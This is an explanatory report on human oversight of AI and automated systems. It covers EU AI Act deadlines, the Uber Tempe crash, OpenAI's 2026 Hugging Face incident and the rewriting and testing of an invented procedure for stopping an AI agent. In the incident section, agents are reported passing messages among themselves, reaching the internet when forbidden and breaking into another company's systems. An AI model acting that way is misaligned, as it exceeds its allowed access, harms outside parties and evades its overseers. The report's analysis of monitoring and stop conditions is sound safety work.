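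These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

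Legislators postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so these duties may not apply to some older systems for years.

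Official guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that these cover only classification, and that guidance on how to comply was still to come. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November, according to the Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, but under the guidelines a company can't take its system out of that class by adding a human supervisor. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

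Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that these companies must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Dividing the work makes it less likely that nobody is responsible for a risk. A company still has to write down which of these people may halt a test at night.

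### Whether people can do the job

The strongest criticism of such laws is that they depend on people watching an automated system for failures, which people do badly. The NTSB considered the research on this consistent: "humans are very poor at this task." People also get worse at it as the system improves, because they see fewer failures and come to trust it, which researchers call automation complacency.

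Uber's supervisor had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds.

Oversight can make a system more dangerous if its designers leave out other protections because a person is there. Uber's self-driving system held back its emergency braking and relied on the supervisor to step in. After the crash, the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. A critic could fairly say that a supervisor in this position does more to shield the company from blame than to keep the public safe.

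Uber organised the oversight badly. An attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The company had put cameras in its cars that pointed at the supervisors, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no effective measures against complacency. Taking the supervisor out of the car wouldn't have saved the pedestrian, because the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

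This reply refutes the claim that human oversight is useless, but it doesn't show that a person can watch a reliable machine for hours. Earlier the same evening, the supervisor who missed the pedestrian had responded to a clear alert within three seconds. People seem better at acting on a clear signal, or at deciding over minutes or hours whether a system should keep running, than at watching unaided. Under Article 14, supervisors should remain aware of their tendency to rely on the machine. That tendency is real and worth telling them about, but awareness may not be enough, since the supervisor in Tempe presumably knew that she should be watching the road.

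To check whether its supervisors notice faults, an organisation can plant some in a safe copy of the system, as with permission requests. Without such a test, naming an overseer is little evidence that the overseer would notice a fault.

### Three weeks to decide

Slower decisions can go wrong too. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The account below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the 27 June entry, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

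| Date in 2026 | Who noticed, and what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and cases of forbidden internet access. | The leaders of the July response did not grasp that the agents were communicating. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity. | They decided that the test did not need to stop. |
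| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail, and OpenAI opened a security incident. | The security team repaired the service, and the tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity. | OpenAI began stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the tests with the intrusion. | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public the next day. |

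OpenAI began to stop the tests 22 days after the June alert and eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reacted sooner. The stolen credentials no longer worked by the time OpenAI asked for them to be cancelled, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

The failure was in the decision, and human reaction time can't explain it. On 27 June the staff had two weeks before the intrusion, more than enough time to notice, read, decide and act. A tool had issued an alert, people had read it, and they could evidently have halted the test.

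It is easy to judge them too harshly. Axios doesn't report how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and without that number nobody can estimate *p* for that day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even so, the threshold would have been low, and a modest suspicion should have been enough, because pausing a test takes some staff and computer time, while a break-in at another company does far more harm.

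The staff would also have had better grounds for suspicion if they had known what the internal team saw in May. A stop condition was available by then: "IF an agent in a test without internet access reaches the internet, THEN stop every run of that model." The person on call can apply it without guessing what the agent is trying to do or having heard about an earlier observation, because each occurrence is enough to stop the test.

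Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios doesn't report how quickly either company noticed the hacking or stopped its tests, so these cases can't serve as a comparison.

### Before the system runs again

OpenAI's first restart, in early July, was arguably a worse mistake than the decision in June. By then a service had failed, the tests had stopped, and the security team was investigating. The team removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the completed rebuild.

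Those repairs were in effect a condition for restarting the service. They fixed what had broken but did not address why the agents had been using the service that way, which the people in charge did not yet understand. A condition for restarting the agents would have required an explanation of their behaviour and a short supervised trial in which no agent reached the internet, which they might have failed on the first day.

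After the July intrusion, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and began to introduce stricter requirements on its models' behaviour, more isolated test environments and more monitoring. Axios reported that it was still pausing some of its work on models in late August. These measures are reasonable, but "stricter" and "more" don't define a restart condition, which needs a point at which two people would agree that the company has done enough.

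Uber's restart is easier to judge because an outsider could check each change. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. Volvo's collision alert and emergency brake now stayed on while Uber's system drove. The software accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept track of an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It could also brake hard to make a crash less severe. However, Uber removed the one-second braking delay only gradually. Removing it fully would have been a good condition for putting the first car back on the road.

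## A faulty procedure for supervising an AI agent, rewritten and tested

OpenAI's on-call staff had two weeks to stop a test, while the supervisor in Tempe had about two seconds. Someone watching an AI agent change settings on live servers may have a minute or so, which is long enough to read a procedure but not to puzzle over one. The wording and layout of the page can therefore affect how well they respond.

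The procedure below and its numbers are invented. An online shop uses it to supervise an AI agent that changes the settings of one server after another, taking 20 seconds for each. The supervisor approves a batch of changes, then watches a monitoring page that shows the percentage of customers' requests that fail ("errors") and whether every server is responding.

> **OPS-12: Settings changes by the agent**
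>
> **WARNING: Wrong settings can take the shop offline.**
>
> 1. Open the batch and the monitoring page.
> 2. Approve the batch.
> 3. Check that every server in the batch is on today's work order.
>
> **WARNING: Wrong settings can take the shop offline.**
>
> 4. Watch the agent work through the batch. Do not interrupt a change.
>
> NOTE: Stop at once if errors exceed 2% and/or a server stops responding.
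>
> **WARNING: Wrong settings can take the shop offline.**
>
> 5. To stop the agent, see OPS-14.
> 6. When the agent finishes the batch, close the monitoring page.

Some important facts are missing from the page. Approval permanently deletes the old settings. The agent has two stop buttons. "Pause" lets it finish the change in progress, while "Halt" interrupts the change. The steps for stopping the agent are on the seventh page of OPS-14, a long document about emergencies. The supervisor presses "Pause", moves customers to standby servers that the agent can't reach, and calls the engineer on duty.

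Nothing here is outlandish. Someone could have added a warning after each of three outages, and OPS-14 may be older than the agent.

### Seven repairs

A supervisor who follows the original steps in order approves the batch, and so deletes the old settings, before finding out whether the batch contains the wrong servers. The new version swaps steps 2 and 3, following Degani and Wiener's principle of putting reversible actions before irreversible ones. Barshi and colleagues add that the reader should learn that an action is irreversible before reaching it, so the new version also has a warning above the approval step that approval cannot be undone.

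The stop condition is in a note, so a supervisor who follows only the numbered steps is referred to the stopping instructions but not told when to use them. Brune and Weinstein (1981), in *Checklist for Evaluating Emergency Procedures Used in Nuclear Power Plants*, predict that operators will overlook critical actions if writers don't consistently follow the rule against putting actions in notes. The rewrite therefore makes the condition a numbered, continuous step, with the "if" before the action.

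"Exceed 2%" may also leave readers unsure whether exactly 2% counts. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem for an AI agent applying a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Strictly, exactly $250 doesn't count, but people often write "above" when they mean "at or above". The shop's monitoring page shows one decimal place, so the new version uses "2.1% or more".

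The "and/or" is a milder fault, because most people take it to mean that either sign is enough. But a supervisor who sees errors at 3 per cent while every server is responding may wonder whether a stop requires both signs. Under Morgenstern and colleagues' rule, OR already includes the case where both are true. The new version has a list headed "IF ANY of these is true".

The writer has to ask an engineer what happens to a server when the agent stops halfway through a change, because rewording alone can't resolve the conflict between "do not interrupt a change" and "stop at once". Suppose the server ends up with a mixture of old and new settings and fails, whereas finishing the change takes at most 20 seconds and affects only that server. Then "Pause" is the right first action, and "Halt" is for a change that hangs. If a single change could erase customers' orders, "Pause" would be the wrong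 first action. The writer should decide beforehand which instruction has priority and write only the result into the steps.

The rewrite takes the stopping steps from OPS-14 and puts them in OPS-12 because they are short and urgent. Brune and Weinstein say an operator's immediate actions should not refer to other procedures. Overuse of references was one of the most common complaints they heard from operators, who did not always fetch the other document. The shop also needs a record of where both copies are.

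The last fault to fix is the three identical warnings. Under the rule for repeating a warning, only one is needed, above the approval step, because approving the batch exposes the shop to the danger. Restarting after a stop would expose it again, so the new version sends the supervisor back to step 1, and they see the same warning. Brune and Weinstein want a caution to describe a condition or consequence without telling anyone what to do, while Barshi and colleagues recommend a command that begins "Do not". A description is safer here because the supervisor does have to approve the batch, and a "Do not" command could seem to forbid that.

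### The new version

> **OPS-12: Settings changes by the agent**
>
> Start here when the agent asks you to approve a batch.
>
> 1. Open the batch and the monitoring page.
> 2. Compare the batch with today's work order. IF any server in the batch is not on the work order, THEN reject the batch and leave this procedure.
>
> **WARNING: Approval permanently deletes the old settings. If the new ones are wrong, the shop can go offline.**
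>
> 3. Approve the batch.
> 4. Watch the monitoring page until you close it in step 5. IF ANY of these is true, THEN go to step 6 immediately. You do not need permission.
>    - Errors are 2.1% or more.
>    - A server shows "No response".
>    - The page is blank, or its clock has stopped.
> 5. WHEN five minutes have passed since the agent's last change, THEN close the monitoring page. The procedure ends here.
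>
> **Stopping the agent**
>
> 6. Press "Pause". The agent will finish the change in progress and start no more.
> 7. Press "Use standby" to move customers to the standby servers.
> 8. Wait until 20 seconds have passed since you pressed "Pause". IF a change is still running, THEN press "Halt".
> 9. Write down the time, the error reading and the number of the last change.
> 10. Call the engineer on duty.
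> 11. Leave the agent stopped. WHEN ALL of these are true, THEN return to step 1 with the corrected batch.
>     - The engineer has found the cause.
>     - The corrected batch has run on a test server with errors at 2.0% or less.
>     - The engineer has repaired the main servers and moved customers back to them.

The rewrite adds parts that the seven repairs did not require: an entry condition, a restart condition, a check that "Pause" worked, and five minutes of watching after the last change in case its effects appear late. It is also more than two and a half times as long as the original. The extra length should matter little during a stop, because the supervisor needs only step 6 onwards.

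### What a faster stop would save

Nobody has tried the rewrite on supervisors. We can estimate its benefit by assuming that a supervisor takes 90 seconds to stop the agent with the old version and 30 seconds with the new one. With either version, the supervisor would spend 15 seconds noticing the problem and 5 seconds pressing the button. The supervisor would spend the rest of the time, 70 seconds with the old version and 10 with the new one, finding the instructions and deciding what they mean.

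Assume also that the agent begins a change just as errors pass the limit, and that each change takes the full 20 seconds.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the supervisor presses "Pause" (assumed) | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further changes finished by then | 4 | 1 |
| Change in progress | The fifth | The second |
| Servers changed once the agent has paused | 5 | 2 |

With the new version, the supervisor acts a minute sooner. The agent makes three changes a minute, so three fewer servers get the bad settings. If errors pass the limit partway through a change, the total for each version may rise by one, but the difference is still three. Neither version prevents changes made before the errors appear. If bad settings take two minutes to cause failures, six servers will already have them when the reading reaches the limit.

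The shop could gain more by slowing the agent down. At one change every two minutes, even a supervisor who took 90 seconds would press "Pause" during the agent's next change. But a batch of 100 servers would take 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of about 33 minutes. The software could also pause itself when errors reached 2.1 per cent, and the supervisor would only have to confirm that it had.

### Working through the combinations

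Before anyone tests the procedure on a person, the writer can list every combination of conditions and look up the required action for each. The three yes-or-no conditions in OPS-12 are whether errors are above the limit, whether a server has stopped responding, and whether a change is in progress, so there are eight combinations.

| Errors above limit | Server not responding | Change in progress | Old version | New version |
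|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop at once, but do not interrupt | Pause after this change |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop | Pause |
| Yes | No | Yes | Unclear whether to stop, or whether to interrupt | Pause after this change |
| Yes | No | No | Unclear whether one sign is enough | Pause |
| No | Yes | Yes | Unclear whether to stop, or whether to interrupt | Pause after this change |
| No | Yes | No | Unclear whether one sign is enough | Pause |
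| No | No | Yes | Keep watching | Keep watching |
| No | No | No | Keep watching | Keep watching |

The old version gives a clear answer in only three of the eight rows. Drawing up the table takes a few minutes and exposes the contradiction, which is easy to miss in the text because the two instructions are in different places.

Supervisors may also be unable to tell whether a condition is true. Counting "can't tell" as a third answer gives 27 combinations, and in many of them the supervisor can't read the monitoring page. That is why step 4 includes a line about a blank page. A bad setting could stop the monitoring as well as the shop, and without that line, a supervisor who sees no errors might carry on.

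The method becomes laborious for longer procedures. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, so the writer has to choose which to check, starting with conditions that could occur together but lead to different actions. A table also can't reveal a condition that nobody thought of or show whether the listed action is right. For example, the new version would look just as complete if the limit were 20 per cent.

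### Desk review, walk-through and simulation

In a desk review, someone who did not write the procedure checks it against a list of rules. Brune and Weinstein drew up such a list for NRC inspectors after analysing 890 reports of operator errors at nuclear plants between 1975 and 1978. An inspector can check 38 of its 46 items from the documents alone. A reviewer using the list would catch the action in the note, the reference to OPS-14 and "Stop at once if…", which puts the action before the condition. No item covers repeated warnings or steps that contradict each other.

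One item requires an average of no more than 1.5 actions per step. The faulty OPS-12 has seven actions in six steps, or about 1.2, and passes easily. The repaired version scores about 1.5 because several of its steps combine a check with an action. A simple score like this can help find overloaded steps, but a writer trying to lower it would be tempted to remove the checks.

The desk reviewer also needs to know what can go wrong with the equipment. Brune and Weinstein found that procedures based on a formal engineering analysis covered 4.5 times as many contingencies as the others. Neither an inspector nor a reviewer at the shop can do such an analysis while reading a procedure, so someone who knows the agent and the servers has to list their possible failures first.

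For the remaining eight items, an experienced operator acts out the procedure at the equipment while the inspector watches. At the shop, the supervisor could use a copy of the system with no customers. This walk-through would show that a button reads "Suspend" instead of "Pause", or that "Use standby" requires a password the supervisor doesn't have. It could also expose the early approval, because an experienced supervisor may check the work order before approving, out of habit. Brune and Weinstein have the inspector look for steps the operator performs in a different order, and for critical actions the operator performs that the procedure omits.

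The operator's experience also weakens the method. Someone who knows OPS-14 by heart won't get lost looking for it, and may fill a gap without the observer noticing. Brune and Weinstein consider the right level of detail the hardest quality to judge, because operators' training varies so much. The shop should therefore repeat the walk-through with a new supervisor. Even then, the times will probably be too short, because both people know that something is about to go wrong.

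Simulation adds surprise and competing demands. Barshi and colleagues divide it into two stages. The developers first try the procedure under routine and unusual conditions to see whether it can work. Outside pilots then try it with only the training that other pilots will receive. If the developers succeed and the outsiders fail, the developers may be relying on techniques that the procedure leaves out. They can add these techniques to the procedure or the training. Each revision needs another test in case it has created a new problem.

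For OPS-12, a simulation with several alerts at once might run like this:

1. The supervisor approves a normal batch and watches for ten minutes. Nobody has mentioned that there will be a fault.
2. The agent asks for approval of a second batch, and the phone rings.
3. An alert reports a failed backup, which is genuine but not urgent.
4. Errors rise to 2.3 per cent while a change is in progress.
5. A server stops responding, and its failure sets off four more alerts.

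The observer records how long the supervisor takes to press "Pause", how many changes the agent finishes in the meantime, and whether the supervisor presses "Halt" first or phones for permission. Other sessions should include the distractions but no fault. Otherwise the supervisors will learn that every session ends with a stop, and the shop won't find out whether the procedure makes them stop the agent needlessly.

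Simulation can show that people choose the wrong step under pressure, which desk reviews and walk-throughs don't do reliably. But it can test only the faults its designers include, and it is too slow to measure rare mistakes. The shop would need about 3,000 runs with none late to show with 95 per cent confidence that OPS-12 meets Sherry and Bashatah's limit of one late run in a thousand (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

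### Testing with generative AI

Sherry and Bashatah propose simulating the supervisor as well. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random time for each step from a plausible range, adds up the times and compares the total with the time available. It repeats this thousands of times and counts the late runs. The range for each step depends on how rare the step is and how easily the supervisor can see its cue. A step with a clearly labelled light in view gets shorter times than one the supervisor has to remember unprompted.

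To prepare, an AI model would turn the manual into steps, split each step into its parts and rate the cues. Sherry and Bashatah present the rating only as a theoretical possibility. They also have the model run the simulation, but ordinary code would be safer because a chatbot can produce a believable percentage without calculating anything. The result also depends on the time ranges. If the model estimates that people notice a rising number in two seconds when they take 20, all ten thousand runs will contain the same mistake.

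In *Enabling MBSE for SOPs through Generative AI*, Abrari, Dam and colleagues (2024) tried using Anthropic's model Claude to split each step into its trigger, decision, action, wait and final check. Claude made the work faster, but it changed the wording, added or left out information, and needed extensive prompting to give consistent results. Today's models may well do better, but somebody should still compare every extracted step with the original, because losing the word "not" from step 2 of OPS-12 would make the supervisor reject every correct batch.

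Other researchers use AI models to look for faults in the text. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) tested two ways of doing this on the technical rules that let devices communicate. Giving a model the whole document and asking what was missing covered less of the text than a more structured method, repeatedly produced the same shallow gap, and revealed fewer problems that involved several steps. The contradiction in OPS-12 also involves several steps, so a writer could instead give the model one row of the table at a time: "Errors are 3 per cent, every server is responding, and a change is in progress. What should the supervisor do?"

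*Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) describes a related method, in which software turns a written process into models that a computer can run. Differences in how the models behave reveal sentences with more than one meaning. For the old OPS-12, one model might treat "and/or" as "either" and another as "both", and their results would differ in four of the eight rows. Even if all the models produce the same results, people may still interpret the procedure differently, especially when they are tired. The method may be more directly useful where an AI agent follows the procedure itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that unclear operating manuals can lead to changes that affect whether a system stays available.

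AI models can also suggest repairs to a procedure after something has gone wrong. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, studied a software team with eight engineers who took turns on call. For 17 weeks, an AI agent gave the engineers an initial assessment of each problem, based partly on the team's runbook (a collection of procedures and reference pages). In the second phase, the agent also compared its assessment with what the engineers eventually did and suggested edits to the runbook.

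The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, but the measurements provide little evidence that the edits helped. Based on the weekly figures, problems reported by automatic alarms took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The runbook grew throughout, and its language became slightly less specific by a rough statistical measure, though D'Antonio and Xie doubt that this measure captures vagueness well. The study had no comparison group, and resolution times depend on much besides the runbook, so it can't show that the edits made things worse either. Even if edits based on past incidents help, they can't replace testing the runbook before the first incident.

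AI models can also write the test scenarios. In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), researchers had a model generate scenarios for testing simulated equipment. In six runs without human help, some of the model's goals, plans and scenarios were wrong, and the researchers had to edit or discard them. With a domain expert's help, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers also deliberately added small errors to the simulated results, which is a way to check whether a test detects faults.

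The shop can run a similar check using the seven faults in the old OPS-12 as deliberate errors. It can make seven copies of the new version, put a different fault back into each, give each copy to a reviewer or an AI model, and count how many faults are found. It should also include several unmarked copies with no fault put back, because otherwise a reviewer who reports a fault in every copy would get a perfect score.
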